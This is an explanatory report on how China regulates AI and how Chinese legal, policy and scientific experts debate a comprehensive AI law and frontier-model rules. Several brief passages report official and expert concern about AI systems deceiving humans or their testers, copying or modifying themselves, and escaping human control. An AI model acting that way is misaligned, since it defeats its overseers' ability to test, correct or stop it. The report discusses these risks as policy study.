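# How Chinese policy and legal experts debate the regulation of frontier AI

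## How are AI rules made in China?

China regulates artificial intelligence through a collection of narrow rules, each covering one technology or one use. Ministries write most of them. Since August 2023 companies that offer generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) to the Chinese public have had to obey binding rules of this kind, but the country has no general AI law. Chinese legal scholars, engineers, officials and company staff disagree about whether it needs one. They also disagree about what the state should ask of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, general-purpose or specialised, and the agents built on them. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision.)

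Much of the argument turns on which documents bind a company and which merely advise it, so it helps to know who issues what.

### The institutions

The Communist Party leadership has authority over the whole process. The Party's Central Committee approved the 2026 legislative plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The Party is also present inside the main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice about newly filed AI services, ends with the names of both the state agency and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body.

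The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, passes laws, mostly through its Standing Committee, which meets throughout the year. The president then promulgates them. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that on 6 November 2026 committee members adopted several laws, including one on Antarctic activities, and Xi Jinping signed the orders promulgating them. At the same session, the committee ratified a treaty to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

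The State Council issues administrative regulations and supervises the ministries, which divide responsibility for AI among themselves. According to *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by another law firm, CMS, the CAC leads on both rulemaking and enforcement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial development and technical standards, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles ethics guidelines, and the State Administration for Market Regulation handles national standardisation. The division is less clear in practice. In April 2026, the industry ministry led the issuing of trial measures on AI ethics review, together with ten other departments.

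Chinese regulators commonly issue AI rules jointly. The Library of Congress's *China* (2023) records that six other central regulators, including the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), joined the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in issuing the July 2023 rules on generative AI.

The technical detail comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Its standards have many drafters. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the most important one for generative AI.

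### From laws down to guidance

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | If a company ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law; Data Security Law; Personal Information Protection Law | Penalties under the statute |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Internet Information Service Management Rules | Penalties under the regulation |
| Ministry rule | CAC, usually with other ministries | Algorithm provisions (2022); generative AI Measures (2023) | Warning, order to correct, suspension, sometimes a small fine |
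| Mandatory standard (GB) | State standards authorities | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI content | Unlawful; the penalty comes from the law or rule behind it |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | No direct penalty, but trouble with the regulator's checks |
| Framework or practice guide | TC260 and ministries | TC260's Safety Governance Framework | No legal penalty |

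The top two rows contain very little written specifically for AI. The three statutes apply to AI systems because they apply to networks and data generally, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat them as the baseline in *Legal Landscapes*. China had no unified national AI statute as of November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report on plans for a broader law. DLA Piper's inventory of AI instruments lists no State Council regulation devoted to AI. The detailed duties therefore first appear in ministry rules. Chinese lawyers call this approach "small-incision" legislation, which means making one narrow rule at a time, each for a single technology or use.

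A ministry rule binds companies, but its own penalties are light. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models. The fines apply where no higher law covers the breach, and only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are grave.

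The generative AI Measures, available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, set no fines of their own. Under Article 21, regulators apply existing statutes. Where those don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly, or order a correction. In serious cases they can suspend the service, which is the penalty companies have reason to fear.

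Recommended standards are not binding in principle, as CMS points out, but Wang and colleagues observe that regulators increasingly use them as benchmarks in enforcement. A company does not break the law by disregarding GB/T 45654, but it must then find another way to show the CAC that its service is acceptable, and the state wrote the standard to support that check.

Guidance ranks lowest among China's AI rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes TC260's practice guides as help with implementation, not binding regulation. One guide, from September 2025, sorts AI incidents into four grades of severity and explains how companies should prepare for and report them.

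### What a company must do before launch

The 2023 Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services, such as chatbots, to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Under Article 2, they do not cover firms that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define, the company must also undergo a security assessment and make two separate filings.

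The security assessment follows GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University provides an English text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The company first samples each source of training data, and it may not use a source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". For testing, the standard's reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a monthly updated bank of at least 2,000 questions that could provoke risky output. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of the risks on the standard's list.

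Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. It should refuse the questions in the first bank and answer those in the second, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by refusing all political questions.

The company submits its assessment report with its filing, as instructed in the standard's predecessor, a February 2024 TC260 document available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document also bars companies from building a service on another firm's foundation model unless that firm has filed the model.

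The next step is the algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider enters its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment into an online system. Officials then have 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. Formally, they check only whether the materials are complete. The text of the provisions requires filing only for services with public-opinion properties. Wang and colleagues read it more broadly and tell clients that the technical type of the algorithm triggers the filing, even for a product sold only to businesses.

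The other filing, for the generative AI service itself, is what people usually mean by "model filing". Article 17 of the Measures mentions only the security assessment and the algorithm filing, but the CAC runs a separate filing for generative AI services and cites the Measures as its basis. Lawyers therefore call the process "dual filing". The company applies through its local cyberspace office and completes the filing with the national CAC. A firm that connects its app to another company's filed model without training it further needs only a quicker registration with the local office. Wang and colleagues advise clients to complete these steps before commercial launch, although the 2022 provisions allow the algorithm filing to be made afterwards.

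By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 services and registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps. Live apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

The CAC can take down a service that skips the process. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the risk is greatest for services with many users or illegal output. It also notes that prosecutors have charged the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content the app generated. App stores also check compliance. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Apple added a page for Chinese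 compliance records to its developer system and gave existing apps until 31 January 2027 to submit them.

### Checks built around content

The procedure is demanding, but most of it concerns the content a model produces and very little concerns what the model is capable of doing. The list behind the 90 percent pass mark shows this best. It has 31 categories of risk:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion of state power to obscenity and false information
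- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medical information

The keyword library has to cover only the first two groups. None of the 31 categories measures whether a model can find unknown software flaws, help a novice make a pathogen or deceive the people testing it. Instructions for making a weapon might still fail as prohibited content, since the categories are broad. The standard also includes some ordinary computer security, such as regular inspections for backdoors. But a developer could pass without finding out how dangerous the model's abilities are.

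The drafters knew of such risks. One sentence in the 2024 forerunner tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the assessments in that document covered training data, generated content and refusals, and did not test for these risks.

Under the 2022 provisions, regulators grade algorithm services by factors such as their influence on public opinion, their number of users and the importance of the data they handle. AI companions must undergo an assessment when they reach certain thresholds, one of which, according to Chambers, is a million registered users. These criteria make sense if the concern is what a large audience will read. They are a poor guide to frontier risk, because a very capable model may have few users, or none outside the company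 that built it, in which case the Measures do not apply.

According to a summary in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* that China's rules focus on service providers and exempt both research and the release of open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of these models.

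### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". CSET's translators explain that in English, safety usually means preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, while security means preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. They translated the title of GB/T 45654 as "Basic Safety Requirements", but the Chinese drafters' own English title was "Basic security requirements", which DLA Piper uses. A reader could easily mistake the one standard for two.

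Neither "safety" nor "security" translates *anquan* very well here. The first item on the standard's list is incitement to subvert state power, which is neither an accident nor sabotage of a computer system. It fits more naturally under *anquan*, because the word is also part of the Chinese terms for national security (*guojia anquan*) and cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*).

An official call for stronger AI *anquan* may therefore mean tighter control of content, better defence against hackers, or protection against loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. The wording often leaves unclear which is meant. In March 2026 the then industry minister singled out safety as a point to "especially emphasize" and said that AI must remain under people's control, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year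 Plan* (2026). That could be a remark about runaway systems or a general statement that technology should serve the public. The risks an official text names, and the tests or duties it attaches to them, are better clues to its meaning.

### Two recent signals from the top

In October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since the law took effect in 2017, and the new version came into force on 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. AI Safety in China translates the last of these as "safety/security oversight".

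The article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and it gives developers no new duties. But it means that a statute, the highest kind of instrument in the Chinese system, now has an AI clause. The newsletter takes this as a sign that Beijing prefers to add AI provisions to existing laws, while DLA Piper thinks it may be preparation for further regulation. The two readings are compatible. Ministries open their rules by citing the statutes they rest on, as Article 1 of the 2023 Measures does, so the next AI rule can now cite a statute that mentions AI.

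The 15th Five-Year Plan, published at the NPC's annual session in March 2026, sets policy for 2026 to 2030. Such plans shape budgets and officials' priorities, and affect companies indirectly. The previous plan referred only briefly to AI safety technology, but AI Safety in China found passages on safety and governance in several sections of the new one. Many of these passages reinforce existing measures, such as algorithm registration and security assessments. The Plan also calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in words close to those Xi Jinping used at a Party Politburo meeting in April 2025.

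The Plan is harder to interpret on frontier AI. It mentions "exploring pathways" towards a goal whose Chinese name can be translated as either artificial general intelligence or the more modest general-purpose AI. Its wording on monitoring and emergencies is broad enough to cover a system that escapes human control, but the only specific dangers the newsletter found in the Plan were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

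## Who are the experts, and how do they reach the drafters?

The Five-Year Plan's broad wording leaves the hard choices to the officials who draft the next rule. They usually work in a bureau of the CAC, which has long experience of controlling online content but limited expertise in AI law and engineering, so it consults outside experts. More than a hundred may advise on a single regulation, and some write parts of the text, as Sheehan found in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

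Four groups do most of the arguing about frontier AI: legal scholars, public policy scholars, state think tanks, and scientists who speak on policy.

### The lawyers

Two Beijing institutions lead the legal debate, and scholars at each have written a draft AI law. One is the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, where Zhou Hui is deputy director of the office for cyber and information law. Zhou leads the group that drafted the Model Law, which first appeared in August 2023 and reached its third version in March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Zhou calls a sound legal framework a "safety valve" and warns that AI's potential could become a risk without one, as Cao reported in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026).

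Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow at the same institute, favors moving more slowly. Zhi and Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, gave a joint interview that China Daily excerpted in English as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Both scholars defend the current approach of writing targeted rules for particular sectors first and a national law once conditions allow. For now, they want legislators to remove legal obstacles to AI development and fill gaps in the law on data, intellectual property and liability.

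The other institution is the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL). Zhang Linghan, who studies algorithms, data and online platforms, is dean of its School of Artificial Intelligence and Law and the lead drafter of the 2024 Scholars' Draft. She wants a comprehensive law eventually but accepts that small, quick rules will come first. Shi Jianzhong, a competition lawyer and vice president of the university, has pressed publicly for AI legislation.

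The two drafting teams began as rivals but have become less distinct. CUPL has lately invited guest experts from outside its core group, many of whom also helped write the Model Law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University became the third group to publish a draft, a much shorter one, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

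Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, works on a narrower question, the treatment of open models. Zhu was first author of the *Science* article about the exemptions in China's rules.

### Policy scholars, state researchers and scientists

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University is the senior figure among the public policy scholars. He chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which in 2019 named "agile governance" as one of its eight principles, meaning light rules that officials make with industry and revise quickly. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, he also served on the expert committee that drafted the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of global priorities for AI safety research. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, counted Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance among the most influential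 think tanks in the field.

He put the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) in the same class. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, but its engineers and policy analysts have worked closely with the CAC, so it connects two agencies that might otherwise compete. Its researchers have shown limited concern about the more extreme risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, they acknowledged in a late 2025 report that a very advanced system might escape human control, but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark. That suggests rising interest, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

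The scientists are a more mixed group. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, wants standards-setters to anticipate frontier risks. Zeng Yi, a specialist in brain-inspired AI, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

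Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, has voiced concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Other Chinese experts cite him as an authority. In April 2025, for example, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji, pointed to Yao and Geoffrey Hinton in remarks to an audience at Alibaba as evidence that China and the United States share this concern.

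Gong Ke's own views are harder to identify. He is an engineer at the Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies and contributed to the World Internet Conference report, but the report states that it does not represent any individual's position.

### Commissioned work and expert groups

In Sheehan's reconstruction of how the CAC made its 2021 and 2022 rules, one bureau writes a text and sends it to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries. The CAC then publishes a draft for comment, revises it, consults the ministries again and issues the final version. Outside experts may help at various stages. The agency sometimes sets up a formal "expert drafting small group", but an official may also just call people he knows.

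The best-documented case of commissioned work began in early 2019, when the CAC wanted to understand deepfakes and the recommendation algorithms that decide what an app's users see. It told the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that CAICT leads in practice, to create a technical committee. CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its members held workshops with academics and the big platform companies, wrote a self-discipline pledge, and drafted technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 AIIA was offering a certificate for news recommendation systems. The committee also asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes.

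Binding rules on both subjects followed in 2021 and 2022. Sheehan credits the committee with helping the CAC learn about the technology and try out possible interventions, a more modest role than writing the rules. AIIA used the same arrangement again in September 2023, when it created a committee on AI safety and security led by Shi Lin, the CAICT director who had led the earlier one. By December the new committee was previewing a framework for managing AI risks.

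Some expert groups are permanent, and they can get ideas into official documents years before anyone has to follow them. One is the science ministry's governance committee. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists Zeng Yi as a member since 2019. In September 2021 the committee issued a set of ethical norms for AI, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called this the first hint that specific concerns about frontier AI safety were entering Chinese policy discussion, but cautioned that a non-binding text from one ministry does not necessarily reflect the Party leadership's views.

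### Seats on standards committees

Experts who sit on standards committees are closer to the text that companies follow in practice. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. A group on emerging technologies had previously handled the subject alongside others such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen chairs WG9. One vice-chair is Wei Kai of CAICT, and the other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

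At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year, which included the safety of AI agents, technical guardrails, companion services and data protection. Loss of control was not a separate item, although work on agents and guardrails could cover parts of it. The chair can raise a subject, but the group also includes people whose agencies deal with hackers, fraud and leaks every day.

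Committee seats may still give experts more influence than most other forms of access. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a post on a Chinese technology policy site, academics argue intensely about AI governance but seem to have limited effect on policy. The post also says that the CAC keeps its influence through TC260 while holding back from new binding rules. If so, drafting has moved to the committee, and the experts with seats there take part in it.

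### Proposals, essays and comments

Experts without a seat among the drafters can try the legislature. At the NPC's 2025 session, Quan Heng and several other deputies proposed a national AI law. Quan is a policy researcher and the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. *Legal Daily* summarized the proposals on its front page on 17 June, and the NPC's website carried the article the same day. The public has seen only this summary. According to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*, the deputies wanted the law to sort AI uses into four classes, from prohibited to low-risk.

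Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body, also make proposals. Cao reported that one member, Zhang Yi, had submitted AI proposals three years in a row by January 2026 and was still asking for a dedicated law. Zhang's repeated requests suggest that proposals create little obligation to act.

Experts can reach officials faster through signed essays in official newspapers such as *People's Daily*, the Party's flagship paper, and *Legal Daily*, its main outlet on law. Shi Jianzhong called for progress on AI legislation in *Legal Daily* on 24 December 2025, seven months after the State Council dropped a draft AI law from its annual plan. *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (MLex, 2025) reports that his essay rekindled the debate over how Beijing should regulate AI. Sheehan observed of the 2017 campaign against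 news algorithms that prominent coverage in official media can direct lower-level regulators' attention to a problem. A professor's essay carries less weight than a newspaper campaign, but it reaches the same officials.

Anyone may comment on a published draft. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring generative AI providers to ensure that their training data and their models' output were "true and accurate". No developer of language models could guarantee this, since the models sometimes produce false statements. Scholars and companies argued over the draft in workshops, articles and lobbying, and Sheehan noted that the final Measures in July were significantly less restrictive.

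It is hard to tell whose comments change a rule, because ministries bargain over the text at the same time. The final version of the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms added a ban on using the algorithms for monopolistic practices. Sheehan thinks the market regulator, which had joined as a co-issuer, most likely asked for the ban.

The same rules also gained an article protecting workers scheduled by algorithms. In September 2020, a magazine had drawn on sociologists' research on food-delivery riders for an exposé that caused a public outcry. The research could therefore reach the drafters without any sociologist advising the CAC.

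After the CAC issues a rule, it posts "expert interpretations" on its website, commentaries that explain and usually defend the text. When it issued rules on online audio and video in 2019, partly in response to alarm over a face-swapping app, it reposted an analysis praising them for "conforming to the urgent demands of the broad masses". The wording is final by then, so an interpretation is poor evidence that its author shaped the rule, though it may still affect how companies and local officials read vague clauses. The CAC chooses which commentaries to post, so its selection is a rough guide to whose reading it finds acceptable.

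### The Politburo session of April 2025

The most senior audience an expert can have is the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials. Under Xi Jinping it has held a "collective study session" roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full meeting. At each session, one or more scholars lecture on a single subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a collective study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture and "put forth suggestions for work", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xinhua did not report what he suggested. Its summary is almost entirely about Xi Jinping's speech, most of which concerned development: self-reliance in chips and basic software, the use of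 AI in industry and science, funding and talent. Xi also said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response.

Concordia AI considered that passage one of the most specific accounts of AI safety mechanisms yet in any high-level Chinese document. But the choice of lecturer suggests a broad interest in AI rather than a particular worry about frontier models. Zheng's fields are computer vision, pattern recognition and computing hardware, and he had rarely discussed large language models in public. He is also a Party insider, a former university president who had been a delegate to three Party congresses.

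Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The published record does not show whether he had told the Politburo the same thing, and he could equally have formed or sharpened the view afterwards.

Xi's three phrases spread to scholars as well as to the Five-Year Plan. In 2026 the CASS group called for "monitoring, early warning, and emergency response" when it outlined the next version of its Model Law. So when the same words appear in a scholar's draft and a later official text, they may come from a leadership speech in both cases.

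### One scholar in several channels

Zhang Linghan has used more of these routes than almost anyone else in the debate. According to her World Economic Forum profile, she sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry and on the Ministry of Public Security's legal advisory committee for cybersecurity. She has also advised for years on legislation about algorithms, platforms and data, the profile says. In 2024 she led the group that wrote the Scholars' Draft, which has no official status but gives officials finished clauses they can use.

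The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise to advance "legislation for the sound development of AI". In May 2025, Zhang argued in essays for *Legal Daily* and *People's Daily* that the law was still as important as before. She wrote that legislative plans change all the time, and that China had eventually passed a stamp tax law and revised its company law even though both had dropped off the yearly lists. She thought the government wanted a future AI law to fit with rules on data, algorithms and particular industries.

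Zhang had spent a year or more on a project that had just slipped down the agenda, but she publicly explained the decision in the government's favour. Perhaps she was passing on what she had learned as an adviser. She may also have been keeping the idea of a law alive in the only terms she could use, since few people in Chinese policy debates "swim against the ideological stream", as Sheehan put it. Her argument is useful evidence of how an insider could defend the change, but weaker evidence of why the State Council made it.

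Zhang was one of only two Chinese experts on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, according to the Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023). The other was Zeng Yi (Responsible AI UK, *Professor Yi Zeng*). Both worked on the November 2026 frontier AI report, Zeng as co-lead and Zhang as a contributor, alongside Wei Kai and other CAICT staff, and employees of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Baidu. When the UN picked scientists for a newer AI panel in early 2026, Zhang told *China Daily* that the panel could help coordinate the response to a global AI crisis (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*).

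Because these roles overlap, counting endorsements can overstate how widely experts agree. A recommendation that appears in a draft law, a newspaper essay and an international report may seem to have the support of three groups of experts when the same few people worked on all three documents.

### Behind closed doors

As Sheehan acknowledges, the public cannot see most of the process by which ideas become clauses. Agencies do not always name the members of their drafting groups, and only some of the scholars who belonged to one say so publicly. The work of the 2019 technical committee is known in such detail largely because someone uploaded a slide deck to AIIA's website.

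Internal reports, which experts write only for officials, are the least visible channel. Sheehan lists specially commissioned reports among the ways the CAC consults outsiders, but he does not identify one on frontier AI. Some closed meetings are partly reported. According to Concordia AI, Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during the 2025 Shanghai conference, but what they told him is unknown. Published research can also omit details. CAICT found high risks in Chinese models that it tested with the help of AIIA's member companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT made most of the results anonymous, so outside researchers often cannot tell which company's model failed, though officials may know.

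The public record therefore favours people who publish. Law professors are easy to follow because they write drafts and newspaper essays under their own names. An engineer at CAICT who sends a memo to a CAC bureau may have more effect on the next rule but never appear in an account of it.

The bureau that collects public comments on a draft gives outsiders a modest clue about which experts were consulted. That bureau probably wrote the draft, and bureau heads tend to call on experts they already know, some preferring lawyers and others engineers. On that basis, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law probably drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau the 2023 rules on generative AI.

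## Should China pass one comprehensive AI law?

The Chinese government has promised AI legislation every year since 2023, but in November 2026 the country still had no general AI law. Few experts in the debate reject such a law outright. Some want it soon, while others want more narrow rules first. They also disagree about whether it should mainly restrain the developers of powerful models or help the industry grow.

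### Four years of promises

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish an annual plan of the legislation they intend to work on. The wording shows how firmly they are committed to a bill, and the State Council has changed its wording on AI twice.

A few months after ChatGPT became popular, the cabinet first announced that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The cabinet's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI Law as a preparatory item for submission to the Standing Committee, but preparatory items have no deadline.

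In 2025 the cabinet promised to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", but it did not name a bill or mention submitting one. A new clause in an existing law would be enough to keep that promise, and the legislature added one to the Cybersecurity Law that October. The Standing Committee did not specify a drafter or a date in its 2025 plan, which Geopolitechs quotes in translation. It asked "relevant departments" to research and draft AI legislation promptly, with deliberation to follow "as appropriate".

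The first official statements of 2026 were no firmer. On 9 March the committee's chairman, Zhao (2026), promised in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* to enact a law on cross-border corruption and revise the Road Traffic Safety Law, but on AI promised only to "strengthen research on legislation". Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, whose ministry drafts laws or organises their drafting, promised to speed up that research, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). The minister also promised to introduce airspace regulations within the year, but set no such target for AI.

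The difference between "enact" and "research" turned out to be large. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee gave the corruption bill its first reading in late August. The committee passed it on 6 November, so the legislature can evidently finish a law in under eleven weeks once it has a bill. The delay over AI probably comes earlier, while ministries and their advisers are still deciding what the bill should contain.

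On 11 May the cabinet published stronger wording, promising to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI". Phoebe Zhang, in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future*, reported this as the first confirmation that China was drawing up a "comprehensive law". The word "comprehensive" was new, but the cabinet had listed a draft AI Law twice before. The new promise is weaker than the old one in one respect, because it does not mention submitting a bill. In the same plan, the cabinet said it would submit an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law and was preparing to submit a law on cybercrime, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

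The Standing Committee published its own plan on the same day and barely changed its wording. In the passage quoted in *Legal Daily*, it again asks the parties concerned to do the research and drafting promptly and makes deliberation depend on circumstances.

Officials at the state planning agency have since been more direct. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the legislative process for "the AI law", using the bill's old name, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on both "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and narrower laws covering data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, Caixin reported.

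Neither official gave a date. The Standing Committee closed its session three days after Wang spoke, and none of the new laws Xinhua listed was about AI.

### The argument for a law soon

Quan Heng and the other NPC deputies who proposed a comprehensive AI law in 2025 made the fullest public case for one. They argued that the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law each regulate only one element of AI. Some cities have broader rules, such as Shanghai's regulation on promoting the AI industry, but these rank low in the legal hierarchy, and the deputies thought them poorly suited to technology used across regional borders. Shi Jianzhong, the competition lawyer who revived the question in December 2025, also wants legislation to move forward.

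The deputies' proposed law would require assessments of AI's social impact, define illegal acts and specify who pays compensation. It would also give the industry more research funding, favourable financial policies and help recruiting talent. Its four classes of AI use, from prohibited to low-risk, closely resemble those in the European Union's AI Act. The Geopolitechs blogger would be "genuinely surprised" if the NPC adopted a comprehensive framework like the European one.

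Sorting AI by use can miss the risks of frontier models. A service that writes advertising copy would ordinarily count as low-risk, but the model it runs on may be able to help someone attack a computer network. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (James Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union addresses this with separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category based on a model's size and capability. The published summary of the deputies' proposal contains no equivalent, so a comprehensive law based on that proposal could still fail to address the distinctive risks of the most capable systems.

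### Existing laws first

Zhang Linghan's essays of May 2025 are the best-known defence of moving gradually. She interpreted the cabinet's looser wording as a plan for several layers of law: a general AI statute at the top, laws on elements such as data, and laws for particular sectors. Under this approach, the general statute comes later. In the meantime, legislators add AI provisions to statutes they are already revising, and regulators keep issuing what Concordia AI translates as "small, fast, and targeted" rules.

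One of her examples was the Road Traffic Safety Law, which legislators could revise to deal with assisted driving. Fifteen months later the Standing Committee received a draft revision with a whole chapter on autonomous vehicles. In July 2026 the CAC also published a draft law on cyberbullying that covers AI-enabled abuse, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). The order she predicted has held up well so far, since bills on specific issues have appeared while the general law is still only promised.

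The method works best where a statute already covers the product or the harm, as traffic law does for cars, but there is no obvious equivalent for frontier models. One candidate is the Cybersecurity Law, but its new AI article imposes no duties on developers. Another is the Emergency Response Law, which divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. TC260 has already used those four phases in its non-binding guide to AI incidents.

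Zhang thought narrow rules would not be enough in the long run. She wrote that AI still needed "a unified, comprehensive law" covering its legal status, governance structures and liability.

### Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin in July 2026

Seven weeks after the new plans came out, the two scholars gave *Legal Daily* a joint interview. In the Chinese original, only Zhi argues for starting with sector rules, while Dai is more interested in what a general law should contain. China Daily's English excerpts hid this difference by combining their answers.

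Zhi mainly argues that industries use AI in very different ways, so a law covering all of them may end up as a set of vague principles. Meanwhile, court cases, local legislation and pilot schemes can give drafters real examples to work from. In Zhi's view, the timing of a general law depends on how well legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules work in practice.

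That approach is sensible for AI in hospitals or banks, where experience accumulates, but it is much harder to apply to frontier models. Zhi offered no test for when legislators would know enough, and the models may change faster than anyone can study them. Applied strictly, the condition that lawmakers first understand how AI develops could postpone the law indefinitely.

But Zhi does want to give some of the present rules more authority. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years included moving the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment "to a higher legal level" when the time is right. The deputies who complained about low-ranking rules want something similar, but Zhi would make the change one subject at a time.

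Dai wants legislators to concentrate on a framework that identifies the social values and rights everyone in the industry has to take seriously, and that settles which body decides which questions and by what procedure. Companies that met minimum safety requirements would have some room for trial and error. Such a framework should stay useful longer than a list of technical duties, because the division of authority between ministries changes more slowly than the technology. It would not by itself require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

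### Agile governance

Supporters of agile governance, the approach associated with Xue Lan, worry that if China passes a detailed law too early, the technology will outpace it and companies will have to keep obeying rules long after they stop making sense.

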